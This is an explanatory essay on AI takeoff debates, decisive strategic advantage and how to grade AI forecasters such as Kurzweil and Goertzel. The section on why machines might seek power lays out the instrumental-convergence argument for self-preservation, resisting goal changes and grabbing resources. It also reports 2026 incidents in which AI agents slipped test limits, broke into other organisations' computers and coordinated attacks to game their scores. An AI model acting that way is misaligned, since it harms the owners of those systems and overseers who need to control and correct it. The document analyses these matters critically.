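The best-known debate about whether one AI system would pull ahead began in late 2008 in blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They resumed it on stage in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes both exchanges. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in a machine's abilities.

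Yudkowsky expected the rise to be local. In the scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team combines a few deep insights of its own with published research and builds a program that can rewrite itself. The program improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. He thought this possible because he believed intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, which a small team could have. A rise that took two years rather than days would still be fast enough for his argument.

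Hanson expected growth to spread across an economy whose members trade with and copy one another. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became much more productive than other people, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community.

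Hanson also compared three earlier jumps in the pace of growth. The first humans displaced their nearest competitors almost completely. Farming spread roughly half through farmers taking over territory and half through neighbours copying them or intermarrying. Early industrial regions such as Edinburgh gained an advantage but needed trade with other places. He thought first movers dominated less over time because information leaked more easily.

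Yudkowsky answered that AI projects were more like species than trading partners. A species shares genes only among its own members, and AI teams of the time mostly wrote their own code. He also thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because better tools had not made their users smarter.

Some of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding about how much an AI's capability would grow. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting growth of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year rise became visible halfway through, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years, though it might be difficult.

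Hanson's list of conditions that help a leading competitor pull away is still useful for checking claims about AI. The table applies some of these conditions, and one that Yudkowsky added, to the AI companies of 2026.

| Condition | Effect on the lead | The AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wins bring resources for the next one | Widens it | Better models earn money, which buys more chips |
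| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it | Unclear, since the companies publish little |
| Information leaks to competitors | Narrows it | Staff change employers, and good open models follow within months |
| Competitors need inputs from one another | Narrows it | Companies share chip suppliers and some investors |
| Each company's output quickly improves its own work (Yudkowsky's addition) | Widens it | Increasingly true, as models write code and run experiments |

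So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. The strongest systems came from companies with thousands of staff, vast amounts of data and expensive hardware, and these companies built on methods published by others. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen after machines began to improve themselves strongly, so history before that point can't fully test it.

### Takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage

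The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the length of a lead with the speed of progress in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He wrote its speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

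Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the economists' model, these correspond roughly to research effort and the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technology and other resources are far enough ahead for it to achieve complete domination of the world. Bostrom argued that a gap between rivals matters most when the takeoff is short compared with the gap. If one project is nine months ahead of the next and takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader will have superintelligence long before the second project starts its takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects' takeoffs will overlap for most of that time, and spies, departing employees and customers can carry ideas between them. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would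 probably produce a single winner and a slow one would probably produce several competitors, while a moderate one could go either way.

A large lead in one technology isn't automatically decisive. The United States had the atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union and didn't use its monopoly to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons to hold back. Bostrom suspected that an AI might have fewer scruples than a government, but the AI would still need some way to turn better thinking into control of factories, weapons or computer networks. Anyone predicting that an AI would dominate should explain how it would gain that control.

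### How much a seven-week lead is worth

In Epoch AI's data on leading models, the median record-holder stays on top for about seven weeks. Even a lead that short could grow large if AI sped up the leader's research. Suppose the leading company builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster, while its nearest rival is seven weeks behind and still works at the ordinary pace. In the seven weeks the rival needs to reach the leader's current position, the leader makes 70 weeks' worth of ordinary progress, roughly the time from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 to early December 2026.

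The assumption that only the leader speeds up produces most of this result. If the rival works at s times the ordinary pace while it catches up, then by the time it reaches the leader's starting point,

the leader's progress = 7 × 10 ÷ s weeks.

| Rival's pace while catching up | Time it needs | Gap when it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 weeks | 70 weeks of ordinary progress |
| Twice as fast | 3.5 weeks | 35 weeks |
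| Five times as fast | 1.4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Ten times as fast | 5 days | 7 weeks |

The gap between the leader and its rival grows by another nine weeks of ordinary progress every week until the rival also works ten times faster, if it ever does.

The rival would probably speed up at least a little, because AI's help with research has grown gradually and several companies have it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan but detailed report, quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic and OpenAI have reported growing automation too. If the speed-up rose steadily from one to ten times over two years, a company seven weeks ahead would be working only about 17 per cent faster than its rival. The full 70-week gap requires a sudden jump that the rival doesn't share.

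The starting figure of seven weeks is also only a rough guide to the distance between companies, because a record can fall by a tiny margin and the new record-holder may come from the same company as the old one. It covers only released models, and companies often use better ones internally. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. In the LessWrong forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month.

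Open models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly ability spreads beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the frontier on average. At today's pace, a lag that short makes a lasting monopoly unlikely. But if progress became ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace, so a monopoly couldn't be ruled out. Rivals would have to copy advances ten times faster to keep the gap in ability the same. Copying would probably slow down if the leader stopped releasing its best models, since rivals can learn from a released model's answers.

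### Many systems instead of one

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described AI as a growing collection of services and argued that the usual picture of a single self-improving mind was misleading. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing code, and some help to develop new services. Together they could do everything a general intelligence can do, and AI research could run automatically, without any one system having broad goals or rewriting itself. People could choose the overall aims and use separate services to check one another.

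The chatbots that followed were more general than Drexler's services, since one model could do most of the jobs on his list. But his main point doesn't depend on the tools being narrow. A broad model can perform a bounded task and stop, and it can be capable of improving AI without having the goal of improving itself.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers agents instead of services. It suggests that general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork of agents, each below human level, that combine their different skills. One agent could find financial records, another analyse them and a third write the report, though none could do the whole job alone. Safety tests that examine one model at a time might miss abilities that exist only in the group. The researchers propose putting such agents in controlled markets with identities, reputations,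 audits and limits on access to the outside world.

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas went further in 2026, arguing that an intelligence explosion would itself be social. They think human intelligence grew through language, institutions and the division of labour, and that machine intelligence will grow similarly, through many agents and people who argue, specialise and check one another's work. They see a small society even inside a reasoning model, whose text can contain something like a debate between points of view. They recommend governing AI with institutions that have checks and balances, like those in human societies.

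All three accounts make it less likely that everything depends on one mind, but many systems may still act as one, just as a company with thousands of employees can pursue a single strategy. Copies of a model have the same training, so they may share the same faults and agree with one another when they should object. One AI company could run millions of artificial researchers, which would be a society as Evans and his colleagues use the word, but the company's competitors would still face a single rival.

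A reader judging a claim that competition will keep AI in check can ask who owns the systems, whether they run on different models, and whether one would report another's misconduct. Ten thousand copies of one model that share a message board provide very little protection, and less than ten agents from ten makers with opposing interests would.

### Why a machine might seek power

Neither a single system nor a society of them has to have goals of its own. The main argument that advanced AI would seek power anyway comes from Stephen Omohundro, who described "basic AI drives" in 2008, and from Bostrom, who developed the idea as *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. The argument runs as follows:

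1. Suppose a capable system chooses its actions by how well they serve some final goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible.
2. It can't prove theorems if someone switches it off, so staying on serves the goal.
3. It will prove fewer theorems if someone gives it a different goal, so keeping its present goal serves it too.
4. More computers and money would let it prove more theorems.
5. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other final goal, so very different systems would try to protect themselves and gain resources.

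The argument applies to a system that plans over a long period and has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. The system doesn't have to be malicious or conscious, and its final goal can be harmless. A system asked to prove one theorem by Friday has little reason to buy a data centre. Even a system that wanted more resources might not try to seize them if it expected people to notice and stop it. The argument therefore shows that a certain kind of agent tends to seek resources, and the strength of that tendency depends on the agent's goal and circumstances.

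As critics point out, a very able system need not be an agent of that kind. A program can translate superbly without having any goal for what happens to the translation, and a language model can answer a question without pursuing anything afterwards. But customers want software that finishes long jobs unsupervised, and operators can meet that demand by running a model in an agent loop. The products people build with a model may therefore have goals even if the model itself has none.

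In 2026, AI agents from leading companies got around limits on their actions during tests and training runs with little supervision, and some entered other organisations' computers. In the largest case, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages and joined the same attack. Investigators at METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

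This is instrumental behaviour of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom described, since the agents broke rules to do better at a task. Their coordination also supports the reply that many systems can act as one. The incidents show that an agent can act outside its instructions long before it tries to take control, but they are poor evidence of lasting goals, because some of the tests had asked the agents to hack into computers. The agents were also nowhere near a decisive advantage, and people found and stopped them.

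People could also give machines control deliberately. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026) discusses claims that some people at AI companies expect to let AI systems take charge. He reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, rejects the idea, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants to use trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of it. Mowshowitz doubts that the companies have a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent AI, and the only plan he considers sound is not building it. In this scenario a machine wouldn't need to seize power or even want it, so evidence that AI is obedient wouldn't rule it out.

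### Goertzel on Yudkowsky's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but in a 2010 post on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he rejected the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof that it is safe will very probably cause human extinction. He called this claim the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Goertzel said he had found no clear published argument for it, so he reconstructed one and answered each premise.

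| Premise | Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Plausible, but great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them | Doubtful, because human values have changed many times and seem robust |
| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a sudden takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and progress to that level should be fairly gradual |
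| A sudden takeoff from a design without a safety proof would very probably end in disaster | Nobody knows the probability yet, and experiments with early AGI systems should help to estimate it |

Goertzel was right that showing that something is possible doesn't show that it is likely. He could have strengthened his reply to the first premise by pointing out that engineers don't pick minds at random. They train systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people want, though that doesn't guarantee that a system will turn out as they hope. His reply about values seems weaker. People have survived changes in their values because the people making those changes had human needs, whereas a machine whose values drifted would not need food or clean air.

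He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe. A proof about a computer program depends on assumptions about the physical world, and nobody knows how to state "safe for humans" precisely enough to prove it. He expected any intelligent system with limited resources to be partly unpredictable. So he wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behaved, and then decide whether to go on. He worried more about malicious people using early AGI than about a sudden takeoff.

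Goertzel's forecast of gradual progress has held up well so far. Researchers have had years to study systems of increasing ability, and none of the early ones suddenly became far more capable. But he also hoped these studies would produce a solid theory of AGI's intelligence and ethics before anyone decided whether to build superhuman machines. Companies are now close enough to argue about that decision, but still have no such theory. His admission that he couldn't estimate the risk of disaster also counts against his confidence that it was right to go ahead.

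### His reply to Bostrom and his case for decentralised AGI

In a review essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) described Bostrom as wanting advanced AI development to be heavily regulated, and perhaps restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers. Goertzel thought that the arguments for existential risk had some logical basis but that their supporters often treated a worst case as if it were the likely one. He also objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured an intelligent system as something that maximises a reward. In his view, a machine that does nothing else might well turn the world into paperclips, as in the standard example, but that would be a problem with one way of building AI. Goertzel preferred a theory of "open-ended" intelligence, in which a mind develops together with its surroundings and its goals change as it grows.

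This reply is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because developers rely heavily on rewards to train today's models. Training with rewards doesn't necessarily make a model seek them, but it may teach the model tricks that its developers fail to notice. A mind that keeps revising its goals isn't obviously safer either, since it might abandon its concern for people as well as a goal like making paperclips.

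Goertzel proposes decentralising AGI to avoid concentrating power. In 2017 he helped to start SingularityNET, an online market in which AI programs with different owners can buy services from one another. He would like AGI to grow out of an open network like this, with many people helping to teach it and no company or government controlling it. He hopes that broad participation will help with the first of Altman's dangers, loss of control to AI, by giving the system broader and kinder values. His case is more straightforward for the second danger, concentration of power, because a network without an owner can't be monopolised.

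The drawback is that nobody can switch such a network off either. Bostrom pointed out in a 2017 paper on openness in AI that openness also brings competitors closer together, which leaves the leader less time to work on safety before someone else catches up. A lead is therefore useful if the leader uses the extra time to be careful, although it is dangerous if the leader abuses it. Goertzel himself has considered an "AGI Nanny", a powerful system that would watch over humanity and keep dangerous technology under control. It would need more central power than any AI company has today, which makes it hard to reconcile with the network proposal.

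### The essays of 30 November 2026

On the same day in November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay calling for limits on AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

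The speed limit bears most directly on whether one company could pull ahead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. If the wait applied to every generation, AI could help build at most about four to six successive generations a year, however fast it worked.

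Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach some dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half.

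If only the leader in the seven-week example waited 60 days, its rival would reach the same level on day 49 and could start using its own model first. Amodei therefore has a good reason to want a law that covers every leading company. If both had to wait 60 days, people would have more time to study each model, but the leader would still start seven weeks before its rival and could still gain 70 weeks of ordinary progress.

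OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for a ceiling on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The ceiling could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, the essay argues that AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. It also rejects a race with one company as "the sole winner". A ceiling would do more to prevent that outcome than having all companies wait, because the leader would have to stop at the ceiling while the others caught up. Amodei's fifth element could have a similar effect, since it would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching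 improvements in safety.

Neither company has said where the first threshold should be. Both are also helping to write rules that would apply to them, and critics suspect that such rules would protect them from smaller competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the complaint about competition. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss, because a regulator that could stop every AI company except one could create the lead that the rules are supposed to prevent.

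## How to weigh forecasters and surveys

Few people have time to check every trend and growth model, so most rely on forecasters. A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster, but records are hard to assess. Kurzweil's scores range from 7 to 94 per cent, depending on who assessed his predictions and how.

### How to score a record

Scoring forecasts fairly requires settling the wording, the deadline and the judge before looking at the results. The scorer has to decide what terms such as "common" and "routine" require, and how to divide a paragraph into separate predictions. If a sentence makes three independent claims, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the forecaster can expect to score 60 per cent when the claims are counted separately, but only about 22 per cent when the sentence counts only if all three are right.

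The score also needs a baseline, because some predictions are much easier than others. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a 2010 IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, gives an example. In 2005 Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of a computer's work, that was already true, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, and someone who predicted no change would have been just as right.

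When forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²,

where n is the number of predictions, p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose four out of ten predicted events happen. A forecaster who gave each of them 90 per cent scores 0.49, while someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Kurzweil's books rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can score him this way.

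### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in enough detail to check. Early in 2010, according to Rennie, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and rated 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. By October he had found 147 predictions in the same book. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) rates 115 of these as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", Kurzweil's term for predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. His admirers still quote the combined figure of 86 per cent.

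Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wasn't satisfied with the ratings he found and organised his own. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, each working through the list in a different random order. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, chose which statements to rate. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told the volunteers not to give him the benefit of the doubt when his wording was vague. He asked them to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether that reader could have profited from it.

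In 2020 Armstrong did the same for the predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers. The percentages for that year come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Marker | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
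| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The two volunteer groups differ by 12 points on the same predictions, so the score depends a good deal on who is judging. Some volunteers may also have been unaware of new products, as a reader pointed out. But neither group came close to Kurzweil's own figure. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Other futurists may have the same weakness. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines reports that he marked his own forecasts from the 1990s and found 88 per cent correct or essentially correct.

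Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, though he admitted he had no decent way to establish a base rate. One of his volunteers saw the problem in two of Kurzweil's predictions about roads. The prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel was false, while the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional was true but trivial. Many of the predictions also depend on one another. If computers improve more slowly than expected, many predictions fail together, so 172 predictions provide much less evidence than 172 independent tests would.

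The 2019 results are worse partly because twenty years is a long time to forecast. The five statements that every rater marked false were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to make a caller seem physically present. Kurzweil did better on privacy, where he predicted both strong encryption and databases that record nearly everything people do. A reader who compared the two sets of results thought that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was generally much better on software, which is mildly encouraging for a forecast about AI.

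Kurzweil got his lowest mark from the software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists. Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, which an article had cited as evidence for the 86 per cent figure, and found 7 per cent of them accurate. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent. Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. His perfect score shows good judgement about which bets to take, but it doesn't show that he could have described 2009 better than Kurzweil did.

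Kurzweil has some clear successes. In his first book, published in 1990, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. The same book's forecast of a public online network is more famous but was less original. IEEE Spectrum points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

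### The translating telephone

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 translating telephones, which let an English speaker and a Japanese speaker each hear the other in their own language, would be "commonly used for many language pairs". He added that this would be a routine capability of a personal computer.

Kurzweil marks the prediction essentially correct. He concedes that no translating telephone was on sale in June 2009, but says several phone apps had appeared by December and one of them, Jibbigo, topped the iPhone chart in Japan within days of its launch there. He had written "commonly used", which doesn't mean universal. He also says his predictions were for decades rather than exact years, so a small delay shouldn't count against him. More broadly, he argues that his critics think such things are decades or centuries away, or will never happen, rather than just a few years later than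 he predicted.

Rennie replies that Kurzweil complains when critics read him too literally, but then defends himself by relying on his precise wording and on unusual meanings of everyday words. For example, an app that has just gone on sale is available, but few people would call it common. Rennie adds that anyone who had started a business in 1999 based on this prediction could have been in trouble. It is fair to judge the prediction by whether a business could have relied on it, because Kurzweil says he began forecasting to time his own inventions.

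Kurzweil also gives a very similar prediction a different mark on much the same evidence. In his document's section on disabilities, he marks as "correct" the prediction that people with normal hearing would commonly use machines that translate speech in real time. He says this prediction refers to a translating telephone and again cites Jibbigo. Both marks count towards his 86 per cent.

The fairest verdict seems to be "false for 2009, but right about the direction". A reader wrote in 2020 that using translation apps in ordinary conversation had become realistic only in the last few years, which makes Kurzweil roughly a decade early. There was less to argue about when he gave a number. He predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM expected to have one running in 2012. Everyone could agree that he was about three years early and argue only about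 whether that was good enough.

### Whether he still holds to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has kept both dates. In June 2024 Gary Marcus inferred from an interview that Kurzweil thought AGI might not come until about 2032. Kurzweil emailed him to say that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction of AGI by 2029. He said that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher standard and might take longer. Marcus (2024) published the correction and stood by his own forecast that AGI would not arrive by 2029.

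Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, and that he was "sticking with" 2045 for the singularity. He again gave 2029 as his date for AGI in a podcast interview that TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarises, and contrasted it with Elon Musk's 2026.

Kurzweil has been less consistent about what he expects in 2045. He has said that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then, but PC Gamer reports an interview in which he said a millionfold. If intelligence doubled every year, that thousandfold difference would amount to about ten years of progress.

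His forecast about lifespans has moved much more. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, Luu notes, he had postponed the date from 2011 to 2029, a delay of 18 years in 15 years. It was still 2029 when he spoke at a conference in 2024, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. His date for human-level AI has been 2029 since 1999. That forecast is a much better test of his method because he hasn't postponed it.

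In 2002 Kurzweil also bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, under detailed rules, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He later made a film in which a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the bet, but says that his vision would still have been essentially correct. That would be a fair reply to anyone who thought it would take centuries, but people who use his date to plan a career or a law need to know how late his predictions tend to come true.

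His record suggests two rough corrections. If his forecasts generally come true ten years late, human-level AI would arrive in 2039. If things generally take twice as long as he expects, it would take 60 years from 1999 instead of 30, and arrive in 2059. We can't tell from the evidence which correction is better. Direct tests of current systems now provide more information about whether the 2029 forecast will come true than his old predictions about jewellery and roads do.

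### Goertzel's dates

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", which made his forecast conditional on effort. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), who collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, call this kind of forecast a plan, because it claims that people will succeed if they commit to a particular project. Such a forecast is almost impossible to judge right or wrong, since 2016 passed without a singularity but Goertzel could say that nobody had tried hard enough.

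In early 2024 Goertzel was more definite, expecting AGI, followed by superintelligence, within three to eight years, probably by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He had three reasons, which the neurologist Steven Novella examined in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024): the recent exponential progress of narrow AI, Kurzweil's general law of exponential progress, and his own Hyperon project.

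Novella thinks the appeals to exponential progress fail because growth in one technology at one time doesn't establish a general rule. Airliners are no faster than they were fifty years ago, and the hydrogen economy expected twenty years ago never came. He finds the argument from Hyperon the most convincing, because it at least concerns a specific design. But nobody knows whether connecting many narrow systems would produce a general intelligence or just leave them working side by side. Goertzel also said that AGI might turn out to need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something", which Novella considers a damning admission.

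The criticism of the extrapolation is sound. Novella is too harsh about the quantum computer, since a forecaster can think AGI likely by 2030 and still admit that some unknown obstacle might prevent it. Goertzel's date would have been more useful if he had said how likely he thought such an obstacle was. He also didn't think that language models were themselves on a path to AGI, so if one reaches AGI by 2030, his forecast will be right, but not for the reason he gave in his argument from Hyperon.

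Novella's own guess was 20 to 30 years, with no calculation behind it. Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions in their collection put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Such a date is near enough to be interesting but far enough away that few people will check it. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, and in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) he jokes that superhuman AI, "like fusion power", is 20 years away. The joke applies to people who keep moving the date, which Kurzweil hasn't done, though sceptics can acquire the same habit.

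### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to grade than Kurzweil's books because it gives dates and numbers month by month. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In early 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were roughly on schedule.

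If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 would become about 35, and the superhuman programmer would arrive in March 2028. This grade is a self-assessment, like Kurzweil's, but it counted against the forecasters and they published it anyway. It covers only the scenario's first few months, and nobody can yet grade the boldest claims, which are about 2027. Kokotajlo's own median date was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so the scenario could fail in 2027 without his forecast failing.

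Panels of careful forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it was 50 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

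These misses suggest that AI will progress faster on tests than cautious panels expect. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because they all concern mathematics, which suits machines unusually well. Panels could underestimate AI on tests and still be right that AI will take a long time to replace a hospital manager.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys and prediction platforms differ by more than twenty years in their dates for something like AGI, even though both seem to avoid individual bias.

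| Source | Who answers | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Anyone who joins the site | One system passes a short list of tests, including a form of Turing test and a video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Anyone who joins the site | One system passes harder tests, including building a model car from instructions | 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Researchers who publish at leading AI conferences | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
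| Forecasting Research Institute | A chosen panel of experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, *if* that happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The four dates refer to four different events, so their average, 2038, is meaningless. A system could pass both sets of tests on Metaculus and still be far from doing every job more cheaply than people. Someone who wants a date has to decide which event matters and use the source that covers it.

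The condition in the last row, that AGI arrives before 2100, also makes its date of 2050 earlier than an unconditional estimate would be. The panel's median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 is 80 per cent. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which must be after 2050. This result is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more optimistic than it is.

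Wording can matter even more than the choice of experts. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers shouldn't be 69 years apart. Many respondents had probably never thought hard about the question and were reacting to its wording.

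Forecasts also depend on who answers. Researchers who publish at conferences know how AI works but aren't selected for skill at forecasting, and those who answer a long survey may care more about the subject than those who ignore it. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to answer one about it. Superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so.

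Survey answers also go out of date. Metaculus users can change their forecasts every day, but a survey records what people thought when they filled it in, and months may pass before publication. The researchers who answered AI Impacts in 2023 had not yet seen models trained to reason. The date from the organisation's survey was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and it has since moved earlier again. Such large changes show that the earlier answers were not well founded. If respondents could have predicted that they would soon choose earlier dates, they should have chosen them already.

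### Forecasters with money at stake

The leaders of AI companies have strong reasons to say that AGI is near, since the belief attracts investors, customers and staff. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and then hears a chief executive say that it will. If the executive would be 95 per cent likely to say so if it were true and 80 per cent likely if it were false, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 34 per cent. The same statement from someone who would be 80 per cent likely to make it if it were true and 20 per cent likely if it were false should raise the estimate from 30 per cent to about 63 per cent.

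A financial interest is a reason to give a forecast less weight, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is false. Company leaders have also seen models that nobody outside their companies has tested. When they publish measurements that outsiders can check, readers can judge those and ignore the motive.

Forecasters on both sides have something to gain, and rejecting all who do would leave almost nobody to consult. Yann LeCun, who says that language models won't lead to human-level AI, has founded a company to develop an alternative. Marcus writes books and a newsletter that appeal to sceptics. Goertzel's most specific argument for 2030 was his own project. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis set up Singularity University, which in 2010 charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on technologies that advance exponentially. In 2026 Diamandis was still citing the accuracy score that Kurzweil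 gave himself, in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.
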